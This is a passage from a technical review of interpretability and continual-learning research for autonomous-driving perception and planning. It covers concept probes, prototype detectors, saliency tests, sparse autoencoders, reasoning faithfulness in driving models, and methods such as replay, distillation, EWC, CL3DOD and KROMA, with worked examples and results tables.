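If the rates are 0.8 and −0.6 instead, the sensitivity is 0.48 − 0.48 = 0. The probe is just as accurate in both cases, but in the second a small change towards "head" has no effect on the score.

In the stability study, Mikriukov and colleagues checked whether random noise in the image distorts this measure by comparing the ordinary calculation with one averaged over 50 slightly noisy copies of each image. In every layer tested, the two agreed in at least 90% of cases on whether a concept raised or lowered the score. The size of the effect was less consistent and differed by up to 31% on average in the early layers. The measure also covers only small changes, so a detector that is already certain of a pedestrian may show almost no sensitivity to "head" and still fail if the head disappears.

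Researchers can also change the image itself. In *Semantically Grounded Explainability for Pedestrian Detection Using Anatomical Proportions and Grid-Based Visualization*, Galdi and Giot use anatomical proportions to change image regions that correspond to meaningful parts of the body, then observe how a pedestrian detector responds. This tests the detector's behaviour directly, without a probe, but doesn't show which layer is responsible.

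### Detectors built to be interpretable

Developers can also build the readable part into the detector's decision. *Reevaluating the Safety Impact of Inherent Interpretability on Deep Neural Networks* (Feifel, Bonarens and Köster, 2021) does this with prototypes, which are reference points the network learns during training. Training pulls the features at the centres of pedestrians towards the prototypes and pushes background features away. In use, the network measures how far the features at each position are from four prototypes and reports a pedestrian if they are close enough.

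On CityPersons, a dataset of street scenes, the detector with prototypes had an average miss rate of 13.8% over a range of false-alarm levels. The rate for a comparable detector without prototypes was 14.9% in the paper's results table and 15.5% in its text, so the prototypes didn't make detection worse in this comparison. The full version of the detector without prototypes, which included features the researchers had left out of the comparison, reached 11.0%.

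The evidence of a safety benefit is much weaker. Feifel and colleagues wrote six detailed requirements, including one that confidence scores come from an interpretable process, and traced each to particular parts of the network and its code. To show that the network met them, they plotted how features from pedestrians and background clustered around the prototypes. They call this evidence qualitative and say that a conclusive safety argument still needs measurable results from test cases. They didn't test whether the design prevents dangerous misses or helps engineers predict them.

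Feifel's dissertation, *Inherent Interpretability for Safe Pedestrian Detection with Deep Neural Networks*, defended in December 2025, provides more measurements and introduces a detector with named reference points for the head, torso, arms and legs. The miss rates below are for clearly visible pedestrians, averaged over several false-alarm levels. A detection counts as a false alarm only if it does not correspond to a real pedestrian.

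| Detector | Test images | Foreground | Background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Real | 1.16% | 3.07% |
| With prototypes | Real | 0.16% | 3.66% |
| Standard, with body-part output | Synthetic | 2.71% | 1.95% |
| With named body-part reference points | Synthetic | 2.44% | 1.69% |

The foreground miss rate dropped from 1.16% to 0.16% with the named body parts, but the training procedure can matter just as much. The standard detector's rate fell from 2.61% to 1.16% when Feifel retrained it and used the foreground miss rate to evaluate it during training. The named body parts gave no advantage with a different feature-extraction network, where the rate was 3.38% with them and 3.24% without. These results support Feifel's claim that interpretability need not reduce accuracy, but they are weak evidence that it makes detection safer.

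Learning to outline body parts may improve pedestrian detection even if nobody inspects the outlines. Feifel, Bonarens and Köster report in *Domain Adaptive Pedestrian Detection Based on Semantic Concepts* that doing this in synthetic images improved detection in real ones.

Every detection uses the prototypes, but it is unclear what they represent. When Feifel examined the five pedestrians closest to each prototype, it was hard to tell what each group had in common. The named body parts have clear meanings, but the detector outputs them alongside its pedestrian boxes. The boxes may therefore depend on other features, as Waymo's path may depend on more than its object list. Engineers could investigate this by suppressing the body-part features and checking whether the boxes disappear.

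## Analysing a network's internal features and testing the explanations

A concept probe can find only what an engineer chooses to look for, such as a leg or a head. To discover a shortcut that nobody suspects, researchers have to start with the network's internal features and then work out what they represent. For a safety case, it matters whether this analysis ever exposes a dangerous fault that ordinary testing missed, and whether repairing the fault improves results on new scenes.

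### Saliency maps and deletion tests

A saliency map highlights the parts of an image that most affected a network's output. In the simplest version, software calculates how much a detector's pedestrian score would change if each pixel changed slightly, then marks the pixels with the largest effect. If the marked pixels cover the pedestrian, the map seems to prove that the detector works for the right reason.

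Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested such maps in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* by replacing a trained network's weights with random numbers. A network with random weights recognises nothing, so a map that explains the network should change completely. With some methods, the map barely changed and mostly traced edges in the image, which are easy to mistake for evidence about the network.

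A deletion test checks whether a saliency map matches the network's behaviour. *Explainable Multi-Camera 3D Object Detection with Transformer-Based Saliency Maps* (2023) applied one to a transformer detector on nuScenes. A transformer gives each part of its input a weight, called attention, when it forms an output, and the researchers built their maps from these weights. They then covered the highest-rated regions with the image's average colour, ran the detector again and recorded its detection score. If the map is faithful, the score should fall quickly when they cover the highest-rated regions first and slowly when they start with the lowest-rated ones.

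Suppose a detector starts with a score of 0.50:

| Share of image covered | Score, highest-rated regions first | Score, random order |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 25% | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| 50% | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| 75% | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 |

The area is 0.15 under the first curve and about 0.28 under the second, so this map identifies important regions much better than chance. In the nuScenes experiment, maps that combined attention from all the decoder's layers did better than maps from the last layer alone.

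The test can also mislead. Large plain patches make an image unlike anything in the training data, so the score may fall because of the patches themselves rather than what they hide. In *Improving Perturbation-based Explanations by Understanding the Role of Uncertainty Calibration*, Decker, Tresp and Buettner (2025) found that models systematically give unreliable probabilities on images altered in this way.

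*Towards Trustworthy and Explainable AI for Perception Models* describes a transformer-based 3D detector in a prototype vehicle, whose dashboard displays explanations derived from the detector's attention weights. The developers checked the explanations with perturbation tests and added calibrated uncertainty estimates. They call the detector remarkably robust and the explanations faithful. A faithful explanation shows where the detector's evidence came from, but an engineer still has to recognise when that evidence is wrong.

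Researchers can also combine many maps to reveal a weakness. *Explainability-Aware Frustum Attack* (2026) found that lidar detectors rely heavily on certain regions, so small disturbances there do disproportionate damage. It leaves to future work training methods that would spread this reliance more widely.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

A saliency map shows which parts of an image influenced the network's output, but not which features the network detected there. If the map highlights the lower half of a truck, the network may be responding to the wheels, a shadow or the gap beneath the trailer. Examining single activations rarely resolves this, because one activation often responds to several unrelated things. Networks seem to store more features than they have activations by representing each feature as its own direction, which is a particular combination of activations.

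A sparse autoencoder tries to recover these directions. Its encoder turns a list of activations, x, into a list of feature values, z, and sets all but the k largest to zero. Its decoder multiplies each remaining value by that feature's direction and adds the results. If D is the table of directions, training minimises

loss = ‖x − Dz‖², with at most k non-zero values in z.

Another version has no fixed limit and charges a price, λ, for feature activity:

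loss = ‖x − Dz‖² + λ × (sum of the absolute values in z).

In a small example, a layer has two activations, and an autoencoder has three features with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). Only one feature may be active at a time. For the activations (1.2, 1.7), the third feature fits best. With a value of 2.08, it gives (1.25, 1.66) and a squared error of about 0.004, while the other two features would leave errors of 2.89 and 1.44. The autoencoder therefore represents two active units in the layer as a single feature.

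The loss function does not require features to be meaningful to people. Some features may never become active, so developers often add a loss term to activate them.

### Giving the features names

Three groups applied sparse autoencoders or a closely related method to driving in 2026, but none examined a standalone perception system. In July, *Driving the Wrong Way* (Motzkus and Bernhard, 2026) studied path planning, mainly in GTRS, a model that scores candidate paths for collisions, lane keeping, progress and other qualities. In October, *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues, 2026) analysed a small planner that the group had built. It uses one front camera, the car's recent motion and a route instruction (left, right or straight) to choose among 50 paths. In November, *Interpreting Driving World Models with Spatial Block-Sparse Features*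 (Tao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied world models that combine scene prediction with driving.

Researchers usually name a feature by collecting the scenes in which it is most active and looking for what they share. In GTRS, several features responded to a car ahead, with differences depending on its distance, type and colour. Another responded to yellow road markings at left turns. Motzkus and Bernhard also traced features back to the camera image, but warn that the resulting maps can mislead because GTRS's design tends to make the centre of the image look important whatever the feature means.

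Gagvani and colleagues grouped features that tend to be active together and found four groups, corresponding to slow straight driving, fast straight driving, left turns and right turns. Assigning each scene to its most active group recovered the route instruction with 98.3% accuracy. The instruction was one of the planner's inputs, which makes this result less impressive. When they varied the inputs separately, route and recent motion accounted for 67% of the variation in the features without any contribution from the image. The image accounted for 14% by itself and for most of the rest in combination with the other inputs.

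Tao and colleagues provide the most direct evidence about perception. Their method groups up to four directions into a block, because a visual concept may need more than one. For each kind of object, they picked the block in each layer whose active area best matched the objects' positions in the image. With blocks trained on the smaller of two datasets, the F1 scores, averaged over three layers in each of three world models, were 0.65 for roads, 0.32 for cars, 0.23 for trucks and buses, and 0.05 for traffic lights, where 1 is a perfect match. Even the best "car" blocks therefore located cars poorly, and no single block located traffic lights usefully.

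The problem from 2018 also applies to these features. A good interpretability score does not prove that a feature reflects anything the network learned, according to *Automated interpretability metrics do not distinguish trained and random transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2026).

### Changing a feature and watching the output

Researchers get stronger evidence by changing one feature, putting the altered activations back into the network and running the remaining layers. In the two-activation example, switching off the third feature subtracts (1.25, 1.66) from the activations and leaves (−0.05, 0.04). If the car would have braked before the change but not after it, the feature affected braking.

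Testing a feature's name by switching the feature off requires two comparisons. The first is with a run where the autoencoder is inserted but no feature is edited, because an autoencoder never reproduces the activations exactly and inserting it can change the driving. The second is with runs where other features are switched off, because if one of them has just as large an effect, the feature's name does not explain the effect.

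Gagvani and colleagues tested whether the image content that activates a feature predicts its effect on driving. They used an image editor to turn green lights red and to add stop signs or pedestrians, and noted which features became more or less active. Then they raised those features directly, without editing the image. Raising a feature that becomes more active at a red light, for instance, should increase braking. The predicted and actual directions agreed in 61% of cases, compared with about 50% for guessing, and the correlation was only 0.17. Some features were far more dependable. For example, raising one of them increased braking in every scene tested, by an average of 0.7 standard deviations.

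In GTRS, the "car ahead" features influenced every part of the score, including the part for obeying traffic lights. Motzkus and Bernhard think the model learned a correlation, since a car stopping in front often means a red light. Safety engineers worry about this kind of shortcut because the lane ahead may be empty when the light turns red. But the score for traffic-light compliance was 0.999 out of 1, and Motzkus and Bernhard didn't test whether compliance falls when no other car is present.

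### An unused camera and an influential tennis racket

Motzkus and Bernhard found a clearer fault in a second planner, iPAD, by removing its camera inputs one at a time. Removing the rear camera did not change the planner's internal features. They also found no measurable gradient from the output back to that camera, which means small changes in its image had no effect on the path. A planner that does not use the view behind the car could pull out in front of a faster vehicle, yet still score well on a benchmark if few test scenes depend on that view. They suspect that other models trained on the same dataset, NAVSIM, have the same problem.

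This is the best example so far of an internal analysis exposing a safety-relevant fault, though an engineer could have found the fault without an autoencoder by blanking the camera and checking whether the planned path changed. Motzkus and Bernhard suggest, but did not try, leaving the camera out or forcing the model to use it during training.

In *What Do They See?* (July 2026), Panda, Maia and colleagues removed objects instead of cameras to study path planning in Alpamayo 1, an NVIDIA model that takes in images and produces written reasoning and a path. In 210 scenes from nuScenes, they erased one object at a time from the front-camera image and had an image generator fill the gap with plausible background, which avoids the plain patches left by a deletion test. Removing a bus moved the planned path by 0.66 m on average, compared with 0.48 m for a traffic light, 0.46 m for a person and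 0.35 m for a car.

Some results from individual scenes look alarming, but they are weak evidence of a fault in Alpamayo. In one scene, a tennis racket had more influence than any other object. In another, a pedestrian who had already crossed mattered more than one stepping into the car's path. Alpamayo's paths are partly random, however, and when Panda and colleagues repeated the experiment with different random seeds, only about 40% of the three most influential objects in a scene stayed in the top three. They also blanked the other cameras and supplied a single still image, so the model was not running as intended.

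Panda and colleagues also followed each change through the network. Alpamayo's language model passes a summary signal to a second module, which produces the path. In about 17% of cases, removing an object barely altered this signal but noticeably changed the path's accuracy. An engineer who monitored only the signal would miss the object's influence in these cases. The 17% is hard to interpret, though, because the researchers counted any change above the median as large. If the signal and the path were completely unrelated, 25% of cases would still show a small change in the signal and a large change in accuracy.

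They conclude that the influence reaches the path by another route. But the second module may instead amplify tiny differences in the signal, as their own measurements suggest. Swapping the signal between the original and edited runs would help distinguish the two explanations, but they only compared the runs.

### Did the repairs work?

Motzkus and Bernhard did attempt a repair in GTRS. One feature, number 177, had a negative influence on several parts of the score, and two others were closely correlated with it. They switched off all three and measured the driving on NAVSIM:

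| Measure (higher is better) | Autoencoder inserted, no edit | Three features switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Overall score | 0.496 | 0.593 |
| Staying on the drivable area | 0.746 | 0.875 |
| Avoiding at-fault collisions | 0.918 | 0.972 |
| Progress along the route | 0.638 | 0.538 |

The edited model also outscored the original GTRS, which had no autoencoder and scored 0.524. The car drove more cautiously and made less progress, which may be a good trade-off.

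It is much less clear that the three features represented a fault. Motzkus and Bernhard don't say what the features mean, and they didn't compare the result with that of switching off three other features at random. The score also depends on the autoencoder. Across five unedited versions of the same type, it ranged from 0.418 to 0.552, a wider spread than the gain from the repair. The best of these unedited versions scored higher than the original model. Motzkus and Bernhard also don't say whether they used separate scenes to choose the features and to measure the improvement.

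Gagvani and colleagues used better controls but found a smaller effect. They trained an add-on that uses the autoencoder's features to correct the planner's ranking of its 50 paths. On validation scenes, this reduced the average distance from the human driver's path by 3.44%, compared with 2.74% for an add-on that used the raw activations and 2.86% for one whose encoder was the same size but started untrained and learned the task directly. The planner's average error was 1.40 m, so the full correction reduced it by about 5 cm, of which the autoencoder contributed about 1 cm. The add-on was not trained on these scenes, but the researchers used them to decide when to stop training. They also measured only the distance from recorded paths and did not test the corrected planner's driving in simulation. The correction improves the ranking in general but does not repair any particular fault.

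Tao and colleagues selected 16 cases in which a world model's plan led to an at-fault collision in simulation, eight each from SimWAM and DriveLaW-Act. They shortlisted blocks that located cars or roads well, tried many ways of changing them and kept one edit for each case. They tested each edit in three runs with different random noise, including the run used to choose it. In 11 cases, the car avoided an at-fault collision in all three runs. It also passed every other driving check, such as staying on the road and leaving enough time to react, in only six cases.

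In one case, SimWAM's plan ended in a collision with a box truck. When the researchers strengthened one direction within a block that responds to the rear of cars, the car slowed down and stopped before hitting the truck. Three random directions in the same block didn't help, so the choice of direction mattered. But the researchers had fitted that direction on another scene to make the car slow down. It also worked when they applied it outside the part of the image that contained the truck, and the change was ten times as large as the original activations. The edit therefore seems to make the car brake rather than correct how the network perceives a truck.

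In a second case, with a delivery truck, removing a road-related block prevented the collision, but so did removing one of three random alternatives. All 16 cases came from scenes used to train the autoencoder-like blocks, and Tao and colleagues leave tests on unseen scenes to future work. The collisions had also all appeared in simulation before anyone looked inside the models.

None of these studies follows a fault from its discovery inside the network to a repair that works on new scenes. The probe studies on pedestrian detectors don't either, because they pointed to specific weaknesses but didn't retrain the detectors to remove them. The unused rear camera would be a good fault to try this on. Developers could retrain iPAD so that it has to use the camera, then compare the old and new versions on lane changes with a car approaching from behind.

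### Written reasoning as an explanation

Models such as Alpamayo describe the scene and justify a decision in words before they produce a path. Reading this text seems easier than analysing the network's internal features, but the text explains the path only if it reflects how the model produced the path.

*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola et al., 2026) compared Alpamayo on 200 scenes before and after reinforcement learning. An annotator judged whether the model's written reasoning matched each scene. After reinforcement learning, the model's path was often closer to the human driver's even when its reasoning was no better or didn't fit the scene. The path therefore probably depends on more than the written reasoning.

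They then trained planners of their own and checked five links in each output. These included whether the description fitted the image, whether the decision followed from the justification, and whether the path carried out the decision. The results below come from about 20,000 scenes in Germany, while the planners had trained on American ones:

| Training | Average path error | All five links consistent |
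|---|---|---|
| Annotated examples only | 6.12 | 27.7% |
| Examples, then rewards for accurate paths | 4.17 | 43.4% |
| Examples, then rewards for accurate paths and consistent reasoning | 4.32 | 61.4% |

A general-purpose model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, judged the consistency. Its judgments matched the majority judgment of human annotators on 87% to 95% of a sample of 100, depending on the link. But the third planner's reward came from a smaller model trained on Gemini's judgments, so the comparison somewhat favours that planner.

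To see how the models handle rare dangers, Foutter and colleagues used an image editor to add fires, wrong-way vehicles and falling cyclists to 66 scenes. Alpamayo 1.5 mentioned the hazard appropriately in 17% of cases and planned a suitable path in 15%, but the two matched in only 4.6%. In one scene, its text described yielding to a cyclist, but its planned path steered without slowing. The planner trained for consistency reached 7.6%, which the paper describes as a 1.6-fold improvement, a difference of five successes against three. None of the models had trained on generated images, and Foutter and colleagues caution against treating these figures as a measure of driving ability.

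Even perfectly consistent text could be a rationalisation, because a network might compute the path separately and produce words to match. A direct test would overwrite the written decision, for example from "keep lane" to "turn right", and check whether the path turns right. Foutter and colleagues define faithfulness this way but train for consistency instead, because they consider such interventions impractical to optimise directly.

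Inconsistent text might still be useful as a warning that something is wrong, but at present it would produce too many warnings. An alarm that went off whenever any of the five links failed would sound in more than half of all scenes for the planner rewarded only for accurate paths, and in 39% for the most consistent planner.

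## Why updates cause forgetting and which methods reduce it

Engineers who find a weakness in a detector usually collect examples of it and train the network further. Training on the new examples alone, called plain fine-tuning, often causes catastrophic forgetting. Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen were among the first to describe the problem, in 1989, and it still affects detectors built in 2026.

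### How new training overwrites old abilities

A neural network uses the same parameters to detect pedestrians in daylight, cyclists at night and trucks in the rain. Each training step adjusts these parameters to reduce the error on the current examples, and examples missing from the data have no influence on the adjustment.

Suppose a tiny detector computes

pedestrian score = w₁ × outline + w₂ × brightness

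and both weights are 0.5. A pedestrian in a bright jacket has an outline of 1 and a brightness of 1, so the score is 1. A reflection on a wet road has a brightness of 1 but no outline. It scores 0.5, and the engineers want it to score 0. If they train on reflections alone, w₂ falls to 0, while w₁ stays at 0.5 because the outline is 0 in every new example. The reflection now scores 0, but the pedestrian's score has dropped to 0.5. Weights of 1 and 0 would handle both correctly, but training finds them only if the data still include pedestrians.

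Some parts of a detector forget more than others. *Demystifying Catastrophic Forgetting in Two-Stage Incremental Object Detector* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) examined the parts of Faster R-CNN, a common camera detector, and found most of the forgetting in the part that assigns classes. The parts that fit the boxes forgot little. After an update, such a detector might still draw a good box around a pedestrian but no longer label it a pedestrian.

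### Unlabelled objects become background

Adding a new class to a detector can also teach it to ignore existing classes. Suppose engineers want to add electric scooters, and annotators draw boxes around the scooters only. Many of the same frames also show pedestrians, who have no boxes. When the detector correctly reports a pedestrian, the loss function counts a false alarm, and the next training step makes such reports less likely.

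Missing labels for old classes may cause more forgetting than adding a new class. In *RICO*, Neuwirth-Trapp, Bieshaar and colleagues (2025) built a test that adds a class and a new dataset at each of eight steps but keeps the labels for all earlier classes. Plain fine-tuning finished with an average mAP of 37.5, only one point below joint training, in which a network learns from all the data at once. In the lidar tests described below, which hide the earlier labels, fine-tuning made the detector forget the old classes completely. The detectors and datasets differ, so this is only a rough comparison.

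Forgetting is milder when the classes stay the same and only the conditions change, for example from day to night, but *Re-examining Distillation For Continual Object Detection* (2022) reports that it still occurs.

### What developers can keep from the past

The simplest remedy is replay, in which developers store some of the old labelled recordings and mix them into the new training data. In the tiny detector above, adding the pedestrian in the bright jacket is enough for training to find the weights 1 and 0. Developers need permission and space to store the recordings, and each old frame adds to the training time.

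Distillation keeps the old network instead of the old data. Both networks process the same image during training, and an extra loss term grows with the difference between their outputs. If the old network gives a pedestrian a score of 0.9 and the new one gives 0.6, the squared difference adds 0.09 to the loss. Developers have to run a second network throughout training, and the new network also learns the old one's mistakes. A related method, pseudo-labelling, uses the old detector's confident boxes as labels, which restores many of the missing pedestrian labels in the scooter frames.

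Parameter penalties require neither old recordings nor a second network. The best known is elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which James Kirkpatrick and colleagues published in 2017. It discourages changes to the parameters that mattered most for earlier data:

loss = loss on new data + (λ/2) × Σᵢ Fᵢ(θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

Here θᵢ is the current value of parameter i, θᵢ* is its value before the update, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Fᵢ, the Fisher information, measures how important the parameter was. Developers usually estimate it as the average squared gradient of the log-probability that the network gives to the correct answers on old data. Fᵢ is large when a small change in the parameter would alter those predictions a lot. If λ is 2, moving a parameter by 0.1 adds 0.1 to the loss when Fᵢ is 10, but 0.001 when Fᵢ is 0.1.

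Developers have to store two extra numbers for every parameter. The formula also treats each parameter separately, which is a more serious limitation. In the tiny detector, both weights are equally important for the pedestrian. If the loss on reflections is w₂² and the penalty is (w₂ − 0.5)², training settles at w₂ = 0.25, which gives the pedestrian 0.75 and the reflection 0.25. Better weights exist, but the penalty doesn't account for how raising w₁ could make up for lowering w₂. Unlike a hard constraint, the penalty also only discourages forgetting and doesn't forbid it. Even so, *Continual Object Detection* (2022), a review of detection methods, found that combining EWC with pseudo-labels gave the most consistent results, though every method in the review fell short of joint training.

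Adapters leave the old network frozen and add small trainable parts to it. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) adds the product of two thin matrices to these weights, and at rank 8 the matrices contain only 16,000 numbers. Developers can recover the old network exactly by removing the adapter. But a single adapter updated many times can also forget, because every update changes the same 16,000 numbers. *Exploiting Stability-Plasticity Asymmetry in Pretrained Detectors for Incremental Object Detection* (2025) reports that its LoRA-based detector failed to preserve old knowledge without replay, especially over long series of updates and across different kinds of image. A separate adapter for each condition avoids this, but the car has to choose the right one, and developers have to validate them all.

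### Tests on driving images

*CLAD* (Verwimp, Yang and colleagues, 2022) describes the familiar routine that motivated its benchmark. Engineers release a detector, learn that it fails in snow or misses tricycles, collect new data and retrain from scratch. They start again when reports of failures arrive from cities that the data didn't cover. Continual learning was supposed to reduce the resources each round requires.

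The benchmark's detection test uses camera images from four Chinese cities in four stages: clear days in the city, days on the highway, night, and rain. Plain fine-tuning on each stage in turn gave an average mAP of 59.8. In a 2021 contest, the top three entries scored 74.7, 61.5 and 59.0, so the third did slightly worse than fine-tuning. The winners stored 250 old images and used distillation, but their largest gain came from replacing a convolutional feature-extraction network with a transformer, which raised mAP by more than 15 points and cut forgetting from 14.3 points to 1.7.

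Verwimp and colleagues attribute this to more general features, which need to change less when the weather or light changes. The transformer was also much larger, so size may explain part of the gain. The contest provides little evidence about how much computation retraining requires, because the four stages together contain only about 7,800 training images.

In a second CLAD test, a network classified objects cut from images in the order a car recorded them, over three days and nights. With plain fine-tuning, its accuracy averaged 36.8% and varied with what had recently been common on the road. Storing 1,000 old examples and replaying the rare classes more often raised the average to 53.5%.

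The *RICO* researchers later ran a much longer test, with 15 kinds of image and 2,782 training images of each:

| Training | Average mAP at the end |
|---|---|
| New images only | 30.6 |
| New images plus 1% of earlier ones | 40.2 |
| New images plus 10% | 43.1 |
| New images plus 25% | 43.4 |
| Best of four specialised methods | 42.5 |
| Joint training on everything | 43.8 |
| A separate network for each kind of image | 49.4 |

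At 1%, replay used about 28 old images of each kind, yet it closed almost three-quarters of the gap between fine-tuning and joint training. Replay beat all the specialised methods at 10% but not at 1%, although Neuwirth-Trapp and colleagues say that replaying a small amount of data beats them all. The best specialised method forgot the least, losing 1.2 points on average, but it learned new kinds of image poorly, scoring about 6 points below networks trained on each kind alone.

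The large advantage of separate networks probably matters less for a car. The 15 kinds include drone footage, thermal images and indoor ceiling cameras, and a robotaxi's detector never has to handle all of these.

### CL3DOD and the missing labels

*CL3DOD* (Khan, Ahmed and colleagues, November 2026) tests how well a lidar detector can learn new classes in stages. On nuScenes, the detector first learned cars, trailers and construction vehicles. It then learned buses, trucks and pedestrians, and finally motorcycles, bicycles, traffic cones and barriers. The same scenes could appear at every stage, but with labels only for that stage's classes.

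CL3DOD relies mainly on pseudo-labels. A frozen copy of the previous detector detects old classes in each scene, and the software keeps the boxes above a confidence threshold (0.40 on nuScenes). It discards any box that overlaps a new label too closely and adds the rest to the new labels. CL3DOD also uses distillation on the scores for old classes. To discourage abrupt changes, it compares the network's output with that of a second copy whose parameters are a running average of the network's recent ones.

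The first-stage classes had an mAP of 46.28 before any update. Fine-tuning on the second stage cut this to 8.18, and the third stage cut it to zero. The final results were:

| Training | First-stage classes | Second-stage classes | Third-stage classes | All ten classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 0.00 | 0.00 | 42.44 | 16.97 |
| Old network frozen, new outputs added | 15.49 | 0.00 | 1.43 | 5.22 |
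| CL3DOD | 43.88 | 66.66 | 55.71 | 55.45 |
| Joint training | 50.53 | 71.66 | 64.34 | 62.39 |

For pedestrians, average precision under fine-tuning went from 61.6 to zero in a single update. With CL3DOD it slipped from 82.2 to 79.2.

The fine-tuned detector forgot everything even though the researchers had frozen its outputs for the old classes, because changes in the shared layers below made those outputs useless. Wu and colleagues found most forgetting in the classifier of Faster R-CNN, but protecting the classifier alone would not have prevented this. Freezing the whole network preserved almost all of the detector's first-stage ability after the second stage, but its average precision for the newly added pedestrians was 0.8 out of 100.

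CL3DOD scored about seven points lower than joint training, but forgetting accounts for only about a fifth of that gap. Most of the rest arose because CL3DOD learned the classes less well initially. The gap is widest for bicycles, where CL3DOD scored 36.3 and joint training scored 51.5.

Much of the method also seems unnecessary on nuScenes. After the second stage, pseudo-labels alone gave an overall mAP of 57.60, slightly better than the full method's 57.33.

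Retention was much weaker on KITTI, a smaller dataset, where the detector first learned cars, pedestrians and cyclists, then vans and trucks. On the easiest of KITTI's three difficulty levels, CL3DOD's mAP for the first group fell from 79.04 to 66.21, and its average precision for pedestrians fell from 66.5 to 53.6. That loss probably outweighs the benefit of detecting vans. Raising the confidence threshold for pseudo-labels from 0.55 to 0.65 kept the first group's mAP at 70.53, but mAP for vans and trucks then dropped from 28.11 to 19.84. On this dataset, the frozen network had a higher overall score than CL3DOD, 52.99 against 50.97, although it learned vans poorly and trucks not at all.

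The experiment sets a harder problem than most developers would face, because a company that has already labelled the cars in a scene would not throw those labels away before adding buses. Khan and colleagues justify the method partly by the cost of retraining, but they don't show that the method saves time. Training on nuScenes took about four days on four data-centre GPUs, and they don't report how long joint training took.

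### Forgetting in vision-language models

Developers of autonomous vehicles increasingly start from a vision-language model trained on a large collection of general images and text. They hope it will recognise things that driving datasets rarely contain, such as geese on the road. Fine-tuning the model on driving data can erase this knowledge.

Mao, Wang and colleagues measured how much models forget after fine-tuning in *The Blind Spot of Adaptation* (April 2026). They selected 1,000 images of rare scenes and asked models to name the objects worth noticing. A language model scored each answer by whether it mentioned an object clearly (1 point), vaguely (half a point) or not at all (0 points). The retention rate, which is a model's score after fine-tuning divided by its score before, ranged from less than a third to about three-quarters for published driving models. RecogDrive had the highest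 rate but still missed kerbs and rocks that the model it was built from had recognised.

They also compared several ways of fine-tuning one small model, Qwen2.5-VL 3B:

| Fine-tuning | Objects mentioned | Retention | Traffic questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.8 | – | 28.7 |
| All parameters | 23.6 | 64.3% | 35.4 |
| LoRA | 23.8 | 64.6% | 22.3 |
| The paper's own adapter | 29.0 | 79.0% | 41.0 |

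In this paper, LoRA, which is meant to protect old knowledge, caused as much forgetting as full fine-tuning and made the answers to traffic questions worse. The paper's adapter selects among several small LoRA modules based on the scene and adds learned prompts to suit the question. It did best on both forgetting and answer quality, but the model still mentioned fewer important objects than it had before any driving training.

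Some of this apparent forgetting may be a change in writing style. Driving datasets often contain short answers, and a model that has learned to be brief may not mention a rock that it still detects. A concept probe for rocks, fitted before and after fine-tuning, would help distinguish forgetting from brevity. The study also didn't test whether the models with lower retention drove worse.

Models trained on more varied driving data generally kept more of their knowledge. The variety may have helped, but many of these models also started from different general models, so the comparison doesn't isolate its effect.

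### Updating before release or on the road

With an offline release, the developer trains and tests a fixed version before any car receives it. If the tests catch forgetting caused by the update, the company loses time but nobody is in danger. Online adaptation could let a car adjust to a snowstorm without waiting for the next release, but the car then drives on parameters that nobody has tested, and two cars that have driven through different weather no longer run the same network.

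*KROMA* (Tian, Nayan and colleagues, 2026) reduces forgetting by storing a separate set of parameter changes for each driving condition. Most of its detector, which combines camera, lidar and radar, stays frozen. A small network classifies the weather, road type and lighting, and KROMA switches to another condition's set only after the network confidently assigns enough frames to that condition.

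If the condition is familiar, KROMA reloads the changes it saved last time. If the condition is new, KROMA tries every saved set of changes on a few current frames and starts from the one with the lowest error. During training, it replays earlier frames from the same condition and penalises large departures from the starting point, much like EWC with equal importance for every parameter. It saves the result only if this performs better than the previous version on labelled frames set aside for this check.

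Tian and colleagues tested it on K-Radar, a dataset with real snow, fog and rain. They trained the detector on one recording, then adapted it to nine others in turn:

| Method | AP with loose box matching (IoU 0.3) | AP with strict box matching (IoU 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 55.9 | 19.0 |
| Best of seven other methods | 65.9 | 38.7 |
| KROMA | 73.6 | 48.6 |

KROMA's benefit varied by condition. On a city street in heavy snow, it averaged 54 over the two kinds of matching, while the next best method reached 18. In an alleyway in normal weather, it scored 22, the lowest of the eight methods.

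In another test, each condition appeared three times. Between the second and third appearances, other methods lost between 0.3 and 17.5 points on average, while KROMA lost nothing. This follows almost directly from its design, because KROMA recognised every returning condition and reloaded the parameters it had saved. If it had misidentified a condition, it would have loaded the wrong parameters. The test used only one order of conditions.

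For each condition, KROMA adapted on the first 60% of a recording and was tested on the last 40%, so its snow test came from the same drive it had adapted to. The results don't show how well the saved parameters would work in a different snowstorm in another city. The small network that recognises conditions was also trained on 300 frames from these recordings, and it has no category for weather outside its list.

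The main obstacle to using KROMA on the road is that it needs correct 3D boxes while it adapts. The experiments had them because K-Radar was already labelled, but a car driving through a snowstorm would not. KROMA also averaged only 2.65 frames a second on a data-centre GPU, including adaptation time, so a car at 30 mph would travel about 5 m per frame. In the standard setting, the check on whether to save an update uses at most 32 labelled frames. Even if the detector made no errors on them, by the rule of three its true error rate could still be as high as about 9%.

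Without labels, a car could train on its own confident detections. In preliminary experiments, Tian and colleagues found that such unsupervised updates can make detection worse than before, though they give no figures. This is probably because the detector's output is a poor substitute for labels when conditions change a lot. If the detector misses people in falling snow, its pseudo-labels mark those people as background, and each update reinforces the error. CL3DOD's pseudo-labels work better because the old detector produces them in the kinds of scene it was trained on.

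An offline release avoids most of these difficulties. Cars can send recordings of the snowstorm to the developer, annotators can label them, and the developer can test the new version on both snow and ordinary roads. The developer could also use KROMA's technique offline to train separate parameters for each condition, then validate and freeze them.

### Retraining on all the data

Most continual-learning methods try to approach the results of joint training, so developers could instead retrain on all their data. On the evidence so far, retraining is usually the better choice when they can do it. Joint training beat CL3DOD by seven points on nuScenes and nearly six on KITTI.

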